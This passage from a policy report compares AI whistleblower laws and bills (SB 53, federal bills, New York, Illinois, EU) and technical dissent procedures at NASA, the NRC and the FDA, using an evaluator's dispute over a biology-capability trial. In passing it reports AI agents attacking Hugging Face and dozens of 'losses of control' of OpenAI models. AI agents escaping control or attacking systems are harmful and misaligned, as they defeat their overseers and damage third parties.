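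The protection also does not require the Attorney General to adopt the employee's reading or the company to reconsider its determination. A report is more likely to persuade them if it cites the clause, the version in force on the day of the decision, and the record that conflicts with the clause. The evaluator could supply all three for the missing trial without mentioning the ratio.

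## How other laws and bills treat the same disagreement

Under SB 53, the evaluator in the worked example must connect a danger to a catastrophic risk or identify a rule the company has broken. Other lawmakers have eased one of these requirements. Several American measures cover serious dangers without setting a minimum number of victims, and the European Union legally requires developers to test their models well, so weak testing can itself be a violation.

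Existing federal law gives the evaluator little protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies only if their report implicates securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. A report about the omitted pilot study might qualify if the omission misled investors, but a complaint that 1.67 is too close to 2.0 would not.

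### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill, S. 1792, would forbid retaliation for reporting any of three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI; or
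- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The employee would only need to reasonably believe that the conduct fell into one of these categories. The bill has no computing threshold and applies to almost any employer, so nobody would have to prove that a company had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also covers every employee, not just safety staff. Senator Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, said he had long worried that technology companies know much more about their products' risks than regulators and the public do (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025).

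The absence of a casualty minimum would help the evaluator considerably. Under the invented middle assumptions used earlier for SB 53, the model created a 1.1% yearly chance of harm to more than 50 people. Suppose that an attacker who gets past the filters has a 5% chance of seriously injuring at least one person, and half that if the true ratio is 2.0 or less. With ten attempts and a 20% chance of getting past the filters each time, the chance of at least one injury is:

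- 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% if the true ratio is above 2.0;
- 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9% if it is not; and
- 0.15 × 9.6% + 0.85 × 4.9% = 5.6% overall.

The evaluator could therefore report a harm about five times as likely as the one SB 53 requires. The harm would usually be smaller, though, and a court would still ask whether the danger was substantial.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) applies the federal bill to an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. The main obstacle under SB 53 is the limited scale of the likely damage. Under the federal bill, this would not in itself disqualify the warning from protection, and the employee could also cite national security.

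The bill has its own weakness. It protects employees who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, but not those who report only the danger. LawAI nonetheless considers this the bill's most important provision, because the employee does not have to identify a broken law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to remove the failure-to-respond requirement. They argue that whistleblowers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, that "appropriate" has no settled meaning in this area of law, and that an employer could cite any response, "however cosmetic", as a defence.

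Their objection about the double burden is somewhat overstated, because a reasonable belief in both would be enough. Their objection about the employer's defence is stronger. In the worked example, management could call its trial and its discussion of the result an appropriate response. The evaluator would then have to explain why the response was not appropriate, for example by pointing out that management had ignored the pilot study.

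The phrase also creates a timing problem. An evaluator who discovers a danger and tells a superior the same afternoon does so before the company has had a chance to respond, so there may not yet be a failure for the evaluator to report. The bill could protect a second complaint, made after the determination, better than the first warning.

The bill is clearer than SB 53 on enforcement. An employee would file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages including legal costs. An arbitration agreement would not block the claim.

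Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, on the same day, and it went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill tracker PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed the Senate version as still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. As of early December there was no public sign that Congress had enacted either bill or the amendment. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

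### The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte also wrote a much broader proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released this House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June 2026. Its whistleblower section copies the earlier bill's report recipients, remedies and coverage of contractors, but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the section as protecting reports of such violations.

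However, the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute for government employees. One of them covers substantial and specific dangers and gross mismanagement, a category that SB 53 lacks. If courts applied these categories to private companies, the evaluator could report a danger and perhaps even an indefensibly careless determination. If courts held that only government employees can make disclosures under those paragraphs, the clause would add almost no protection. Judges usually try to give every clause some effect, but an employee deciding whether to report could not be sure that they would do so here.

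The draft would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development to include deciding before deployment whether a model satisfies "safety or capability thresholds". California would therefore have great difficulty enforcing a company's duty to follow its safety framework when the company makes that decision. It is less clear whether the draft would block SB 53's ban on retaliation, which regulates employment but applies only to frontier developers. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, so California's general whistleblower provision, section 1102.5, should remain enforceable.

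On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives followed with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as part of the same broader framework. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes nine sections, none of them about whistleblowers. The sponsors may intend to pass whistleblower protections separately, but this bill alone would not protect the evaluator.

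The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) could change what an evaluator in California can report. It bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the laws the act is aimed at. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would probably survive, since it concerns what employees disclose rather than what developers must disclose. Reports that a company broke SB 53's transparency rules would be much less useful if California could no longer enforce those rules.

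However, the bill would create a federal duty for large developers to comply with their published frameworks. Section 1102.5 covers violations of both federal and state law, so the evaluator could report the skipped trial as a federal violation instead. In practice, employees of companies that SB 53 covers but the federal duty does not would lose the most. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a "large" developer under the bill must have at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue.

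Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to work on the text in September and to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees.

### New York and Illinois

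New York law already provides much of what the federal sponsors want, in a statute that does not mention AI. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about an activity that they reasonably believe breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of casualties and does not require employees to show that the employer failed to respond. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors.

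An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious or the employee reasonably fears that a supervisor would destroy evidence. An evaluator who has already argued with management about the trial should easily meet the notice requirement.

Two evaluators who ran the same trial for the same company could therefore have different rights. The one employed in New York could report that the model was likely to help someone poison a dozen people. The one employed in San Francisco could report a danger only if the predicted harm met SB 53's casualty minimum or the evaluator could identify a law that the company had broken.

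The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, adds to this mainly by imposing duties on large developers, such as publishing safety frameworks. Employees can report breaches of those duties under section 740. The Future of Privacy Forum credits California's and Illinois's AI legislation, but not New York's, with requiring developers to tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

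Illinois's legislature passed a similar AI bill, SB 315, in 2026. It includes protection from retaliation, the notice and the anonymous channel. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the texts in June, and by late July Trahan's office was listing it among state statutes. An Illinois bill becomes law without a signature if the governor does not veto it within 60 days of receiving it.

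Illinois's general law may be more useful to the evaluator. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegality, but Illinois amended its Whistleblower Act, effective January 2025, to also cover substantial and specific dangers. The Illinois law requires a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than a reasonable one, so an evaluator who honestly miscalculated the interval could be protected in Illinois but not in New York.

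### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The Directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, shareholders, self-employed contractors and people who work for contractors or suppliers. It would therefore cover the laboratory staff who ran a pilot study on a developer's behalf, whereas SB 53 would not.

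The directive protects reporters only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach, so a warning about danger is not enough by itself. But a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them, and the rules cover more matters of technical judgment than California's do. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and assess and mitigate the risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

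This makes the evaluator's complaint about weak elicitation much easier to frame as a violation than it is in California. An evaluator in Europe could argue that testing a model that refuses questions is not state of the art, regardless of the company's framework. The EU's voluntary code of practice supports that argument because it calls for signatories to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve. An employee who objects that the filters are too weak could likewise allege a failure to mitigate. The dispute over whether to compare 1.67 or 2.4 with the threshold remains difficult because competent testers can disagree.

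Staff can report to national authorities or directly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Office opened an online tool that lets people send encrypted, anonymous reports and receive follow-up questions.

The directive also protects disclosure to the public, under either of two conditions:

- the person has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months and up to six in justified cases; or
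- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy evidence.

In 2024, the *Right to Warn* signatories asked for protection after other processes had "failed", but they left open what counts as failure. Under the first condition, the test is whether appropriate action was taken. According to the directive's recitals, that depends on objective criteria, linked to the authority's duty to check the allegation and end any breach. If the AI Office examined the trial competently and sided with management, the evaluator could not publish merely because they still disagreed.

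The directive may do little for staff in San Francisco. It operates through the national laws of EU member states, so an employee dismissed under a California contract would probably struggle to enforce it. They could still send a report to the AI Office, which could question the company about it.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Who is covered | Contractors | Protected content | Recipients | Public disclosure | Remedies |
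|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | No | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | No | Injunction, legal fees; damages uncertain |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees | Independent contractors | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; breach of federal law; security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues able to act | Not mentioned | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
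| Great American AI Act (draft) | Current and former employees | Independent contractors | Breach of federal law; perhaps a substantial and specific danger | As in the bill above | Not mentioned | As in the bill above |
| Section 740, New York | Current and former employees | Many individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger; breach of law | Supervisors, public bodies | No | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
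| Whistleblower Act, Illinois | Employees | Some, under a broad definition of employee | Substantial and specific danger; breach of law | Supervisors, officers, directors, public bodies | No | Reinstatement, back pay, limited extra damages, legal fees |
| Whistleblower Directive, EU | Workers, former workers, applicants, shareholders | Yes, and their staff | Breach of the AI Act, including defeating its purpose | Internal channels, national authorities, AI Office | Yes, on conditions | Interim relief, compensation under national law |

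### Which wording reaches an honest technical disagreement

Of the American texts, New York's strikes the best balance for the evaluator. Its test is whether there is good reason to think the model dangerous, which is close to what the evaluator actually believes. SB 53 also requires an estimate of casualties, which a biology tester is badly placed to make, and the federal bill also requires an argument about management's response. Illinois protects more mistaken reports, but its good-faith standard gives staff less reason to check their figures before reporting.

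None of the danger-based laws protects disagreement as such. An employee who believes only that management applied the wrong statistical test has no danger to report in either New York or California. The European approach suits that employee better if the test falls below the state of the art, because poor method can be a breach even when nobody can show that harm is likely.

A legislature could both protect reports of serious danger and set a minimum standard for capability tests. But what counts as state of the art in testing changes within months, so either officials would have to keep revising the standard or courts would have to decide what was state of the art on a given date.

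Wider wording will also lead to more weak reports. A mistaken report takes up officials' time, and the employer may find it harder to dismiss a poor performer who has filed one. But protection from retaliation does not oblige anyone to accept the report, and requiring a reasonable belief and a specific danger would already exclude a bare assertion that the company is moving too fast. In a small team of evaluators, the more serious problem is probably that an employee stays silent because they cannot tell whether the expected harm would affect more than 50 people.

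The risk of exposing secrets depends mainly on who may receive a report. The federal bill carries more risk than SB 53 because it lets an employee report to any member of Congress, whose office may have no secure way to handle a protocol for dangerous biology. Public disclosure is riskier still because it can't be undone. EU law reduces this risk by normally giving an authority time to act before an employee goes public, though an employee who wrongly thinks the danger is imminent could publish immediately.

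### Proposed amendments and the objections to them

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed many changes to the federal bill besides deleting the phrase about an appropriate response. The most useful for threshold disputes would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Outside evaluators often work for an organisation that has a partnership with the developer but no paid contract, so they may not be covered by the bill's reference to independent contractors. These evaluators are well placed to notice that a developer has reported results selectively or set up a test that understates capability.

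The same analysis recommends protecting reports that a company broke a state's AI law. Without this change, federal law would not cover a report that a developer had violated SB 53. Another amendment would protect people who help a colleague report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break the law. For example, it would protect an evaluator who refused to sign a false statement that all required trials had taken place.

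Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If "back pay" excluded equity, double back pay for a year would be between $479,000 and $624,000, roughly the engineer's total pay for that year. Including equity would raise it to $1.1 million. The bill's separate compensatory damages might cover some of the difference, but the law on unvested equity is unsettled.

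They also want companies fined up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, 5,000 times the most that California's Labor Commissioner can impose for retaliation. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison, for up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. Other amendments would allow early injunctions, protect staff whose visas depend on their employer, and ban confidentiality agreements that discourage protected reports.

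Employers have reasons to resist some of these proposals. One amendment would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a doubtful report first to gain this protection. The employer could still disprove retaliation with earlier records, so the rule would mainly burden companies that keep bad records. The threat of prison could have a worse side effect, by making managers reluctant to criticise an evaluator's analysis even when it is wrong. The proposed offence requires intent to retaliate, but a cautious manager might not rely on that.

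AI companies' main recorded objection to whistleblower laws is that staff would reveal trade secrets, and it applies most strongly to the amendment on public disclosure. The amendment would protect employees who go public after official channels fail to act adequately within a reasonable time. It would also protect employees who go public if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and serious, or that reporting "through internal or external channels" would be futile or lead to retaliation. Classified information would remain excluded.

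Federal courts protected some of what the police chief Teresa Chambers told The Washington Post, so Gitau and colleagues overstate the case when they call protection for going directly to the public unprecedented in the United States. But Chambers was a government employee, and private-sector staff have had much less protection of this kind.

The word "or" in the proposal's futility condition is a more serious problem. An evaluator who reasonably expected management to ignore a complaint could apparently go straight to the press, even if a regulator was willing to listen. Changing "or" to "and" would require the employee to have good reason to distrust both management and the regulator, and would bring the proposal closer to the European rule.

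## Who can judge a technical dispute: regulators, outside reviewers and formal dissent procedures

A law against retaliation can protect the job of the evaluator in the worked example, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a ratio of 1.67 was good enough. Resolving that dispute takes someone who can see the trial data, understands the biology and the statistics, and has the authority to change the determination or at least delay a release. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone that role. Some government agencies that manage or regulate other dangerous technologies have procedures for resolving technical disputes, and AI companies have begun to experiment with outside review.

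### What California's agencies can do with a report

The Attorney General can investigate a company, subpoena documents and sue. These powers are better suited to enforcing rules than to settling whether a technical inference is sound. The office lacks a clear mandate when nobody has broken the law, and LawAI noted in January 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

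Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The evaluator could file such a report after an incident, but not about a disputed trial, because that doesn't count as an incident.

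The office also receives confidential summaries from large developers of the risks from internal use, which might reveal that a company had described a trial too favourably. But LawAI found that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it can pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government.

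SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, so neither agency has an official standard for judging a capability test. A state biologist who read the evaluator's report could say that the trial was small, but could not cite a rule on how large it should have been. LawAI recommended that both agencies obtain specialised expertise and work closely together.

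The evidence is also hard to handle, since a full account of a biology trial could help an attacker. The Attorney General's office would need a reviewer with the right training and a secure place to read it. If the office sent the evidence to an outside expert, it would have to trust that person with the company's secrets as well.

### The suit against OpenAI

California has shown that it will act against a frontier developer after a serious incident. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law. He served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

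Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices, any profits made from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. But it could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people a statement misled. The orders and lost profits could also matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

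Bonta's use of public nuisance law qualifies LawAI's conclusion about the lack of a mandate. Public nuisance law concerns interference with rights a community shares and does not depend on a breach of SB 53. The state may therefore be able to act on some dangers that the AI statute doesn't forbid, although no court has yet accepted the argument in this case.

The suit is weaker evidence that the state would act on the evaluator's report. By the time Bonta sued, about 700 agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, over two and a half days, and Hugging Face had told OpenAI about it. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was much closer to a threshold dispute and involved no known injury, and no public enforcement action followed.

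Even with a subpoena, the state had not obtained a full set of test records. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its losses of control. The company disputes that it was obstructive. A spokesperson said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

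A covered employee could tell investigators which records exist and what to ask for. Bonta's lawyers already quote a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That quotation supports a general claim of danger, but to judge a determination, the state would need the underlying results and someone to interpret them.

### What 30 whistleblowers did when they reported

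People who get no answer inside an organisation tend to take their concern outside it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields.

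Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

The ranges account for missing information but not for sampling error, which alone would widen the estimate for retaliation to between 39% and 81% with 30 cases. Beri and Baker also sampled only famous cases in which the report had succeeded, which probably makes anonymity look rarer than it is. They note that another study, which did not have the bias towards fame, found the same movement towards outside recipients.

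The sample is also a limited guide to threshold disputes. At least 90% of these whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which was most often fraud or a safety violation. An evaluator in a threshold dispute knows the test results but not whether management has done anything wrong. A study of people who exposed frauds therefore offers some evidence of the harm people suffer for reporting, but little of how often a technical dissenter is right.

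Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty their reports led to. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30%, and Beri and Baker would offer a larger share for AI unless the penalties were very large. At the commission's rates, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would yield an award of $100,000 to $300,000, well under a year's pay for many engineers at frontier developers. An evaluator who correctly reported a danger that broke no rule would earn nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

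Their recommendations on staffing and advice are more useful here. The commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that it has only 30 to 50 employees to review tips, or about 500 to 830 tips each. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but each technical tip could take weeks to assess. The proposed advice service could help the evaluator decide, before anyone's job is at stake, whether the trial gives reasonable cause for a report.

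### Challenger and NASA's formal dissent

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and did not want to launch below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

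Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the managers had expected them to prove the launch unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove that it was safe. The evaluator and management also disagree about who has to prove their case. The engineers had good evidence but did not present it as well as they could have, because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, also looked at the undamaged flights. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If the seven damaged flights had been distributed at random among the 24, the chance of their including the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300.

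The commission also found that the officials with final authority over the launch had not known about the engineers' original advice. NASA's present rules on *formal dissent*, set out in its requirements for managing space flight programmes, are meant to get such advice to the people who decide. Someone who thinks a decision is seriously against NASA's interests can ask for a formal review, which works as follows:

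1. The two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. In an urgent case they can present it orally and complete the record afterwards.
2. They take it to the next level of management, and notify the separate chain of technical authority for engineering, safety or health.
3. A manager decides. The decision goes to the dissenter and into the programme's records.
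4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal upwards, as far as the NASA Administrator.

The rules set no general deadline, and the record does not automatically become public. NASA also does not appear to publish regular figures on how many people use the process or suffer for using it.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, put on record their objections to launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. Foam had fatally damaged Columbia three years earlier. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He accepted some risk to the vehicle, but reasoned that the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, partly because the crew had that refuge, and Discovery returned safely.

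One safe flight does not prove Griffin right, since even a risky launch usually succeeds. But Griffin knew about the objection when he made the decision, and he answered it with a reason that others could examine. The objection from Thiokol's engineers never reached the person who made the final launch decision.

### The nuclear regulator's independent panel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives dissenters something NASA does not, an independent technical review. Employees and contractors can file a *differing professional opinion* against an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy matter. The agency's Management Directive 10.159 governs the procedure:

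1. The employee describes the position, the objection and its likely consequences in writing. A programme manager checks that the submission qualifies.
2. A panel of three people who were not involved in the original decision reviews it. The employee proposes candidates for one of the seats.
3. The panel agrees a statement of the issues with the employee, examines the evidence and writes a report with recommendations.
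4. A senior manager, usually an office director or regional administrator, decides.
5. The employee can appeal, normally to the agency's Executive Director for Operations.

The agency has aimed to decide complex cases in about four months. It can publish the file if the employee wants it to, after removing sensitive material.

Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the agency's formal dissent procedure in July 2013. New studies had found that nearby faults could shake the ground at 0.6 to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. One earthquake standard in the plant's licence used 0.4, while a separate evaluation for the Hosgri fault had used 0.75. Peck thought the 0.4 standard applied and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it met the licence. The agency compared the new results with the 0.75 figure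 instead.

This dispute closely resembles the argument over whether to compare 1.67 or 2.4 with the threshold, because both sides accepted the measurements. The panel found no immediate safety concern and supported the agency's approach. The office director agreed in May 2014, and the Executive Director rejected Peck's appeal that September, almost 14 months after Peck filed his dissent. The plant operated throughout, and the NRC then released the case file, so outsiders could read Peck's argument beside the panel's reply.

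Staff use the procedure only a few times in a typical year. The directive forbids retaliation, but a 2018 internal study of reprisal at the agency found that some employees who raised differing views believed they had suffered for it and that others stayed silent out of fear.

### The drug regulator's appeal and published record

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), scientists first try to resolve a dispute within their own centre, such as the one for drugs. If that fails, they can appeal to the agency's leadership. A board chaired by the chief scientist then reviews the dispute and advises the Commissioner, mainly on whether the centre followed its procedures and properly considered the dissenting view.

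In July 2016 Ellis Unger, who directed one of the FDA's drug evaluation offices, appealed against his superior Janet Woodcock's decision to approve eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 12 patients, the drug had raised the average level of a muscle protein from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal. The law allowed early approval if such a change was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Woodcock thought the increase met that standard, and Unger disagreed.

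The acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, shared Unger's doubts about the evidence, but the Commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgment. The FDA approved the drug on 19 September, two months after the appeal. Having a more expert reader review the data did not settle the dispute, because the scientists disagreed about how much evidence the words "reasonably likely" required.

The FDA's rules on publication may be more useful to AI companies than its appeal process. When the agency approves a drug with a new active ingredient, federal law requires it to publish a summary review that notes disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Managers may not alter a scientist's completed review. If the developer in the worked example followed these rules, it would have to publish the evaluator's interpretation of the interval next to its own conclusion, with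 hazardous details removed.

The FDA's history also shows that a dispute procedure does not by itself protect staff who raise concerns through other channels. From 2008, a group of FDA scientists who reviewed medical devices complained to Congress and others that the agency was approving unsafe products. The agency later monitored their computers and gathered some 80,000 pages of documents, according to a 2012 New York Times report. The FDA said it was investigating leaks of companies' confidential information. An AI developer could give the same reason, perhaps truthfully, for investigating an evaluator.

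### Outside reviewers

Unlike NASA, the NRC and the FDA, the executives of an AI company sell what they are judging. A company can reduce this conflict of interest by paying or inviting outsiders to check its work, as Anthropic has done with METR.

Under section 3.6 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must choose reviewers with expertise in dangerous-capability tests and in how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. The company should also avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on such work. It consults the Board on the choice and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

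The reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week of the Board and the Trust, with redactions only where the law forbids disclosure or Anthropic would otherwise lose a legal right. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how sound its analysis is, which main claims the reviewer disputes and how to reduce the risk. The reviewer also judges whether the public redactions were reasonable and whether they hide anything material to a disagreement. Confidential information stays protected, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict criticism of the report or of its conduct.

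These terms suit a critic of the published reasoning but help the evaluator less. Management approves the report before the Board sees it, so the public comments may arrive more than a month after the decision, and nobody has to change it in response. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the Board and the Trust consider a report, but has not promised to. The policy also gives reviewers no right to interview staff, so they might never hear of the pilot study.

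Crossing the biology threshold does not trigger a mandatory review, so a dispute about biology might not get one. But if crossing the automated research threshold triggered a review of the same report, the reviewers would also receive its biology section.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to manage the risk. Anthropic's yearly procedural check is a compliance review, and only an adequacy review could assess whether 40 participants were enough.

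Homewood and colleagues' least demanding version of the review uses an accounting firm and documents about how the company is organised, and doesn't delay any release. A more ambitious version adds a firm that evaluates AI models, staff interviews and a yearly schedule, and the company would delay certain actions until it complied in a few key areas. The most comprehensive version also gives reviewers access to technical information. Interviews would help the evaluator most, because a member of the testing team could mention the pilot study. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. They also warn that staff may censor themselves, so the interviews would need to be confidential, and the reviewer would have to avoid quoting anything that only one person could have known.

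More access also raises the risk of leaks. A study they cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The authors suggest tracking which files reviewers open, dividing access among them and letting them read sensitive papers only in secure rooms. These precautions seem practical for one biology trial but would be harder to maintain if a reviewer needed to run tests on an unreleased model.

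### Which arrangement would settle the biology trial

| Arrangement | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the Attorney General | Whether the company broke a binding promise or misled the public | Whether a lawful reading of the trial was scientifically sound |
| Yearly compliance review | Whether the company skipped the second trial | Whether the trial it did run was good enough |
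| External review on Anthropic's terms | Whether the published reasoning persuades a competent outsider | What the company does next |
| NRC-style panel | Whether refusals and the pilot study change the result | Whether management accepts the panel's advice |
| NASA-style appeal | Which reading of the threshold the company will apply | Whether the person who chooses it understands the science |

The NRC's panel comes closest to what the evaluator needs. Three people who had not worked on the trial, one chosen from the evaluator's list, could examine the raw scores, ask why the tested model refused some questions, and recommend a new trial without refusals. They could also combine the pilot results with those of the main trial, which raises the best estimate of the ratio from 1.67 to 1.86. At least one member should come from outside the company, since everyone inside has a stake in the release.

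More data might not end the dispute. If a larger trial also found a ratio of 1.86, with the same spread of scores, it would need about 460 people in each group, rather than 70, to bring the upper end of the interval below 2.0. A company is unlikely to recruit more than 900 people for one determination, so someone would have to decide whether a best estimate below the threshold is enough. Biologists have no special authority to make that decision, because it is about how much risk to accept.

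The company could make that choice in its framework before it runs the trial. Otherwise the panel should report its best estimate and the remaining uncertainty to the board, which would decide and give reasons. The company should publish both views. The board could still choose badly, but if three independent reviewers had confirmed the calculation, it could not treat the evaluator's objection as a misunderstanding of the data.

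### Delay and ritual

Peck's case took almost 14 months, which is longer than many AI models remain their developer's best. A competitor could release several models while a panel was still reviewing an objection. Employees might also file weak objections to stop a launch they disliked for other reasons.

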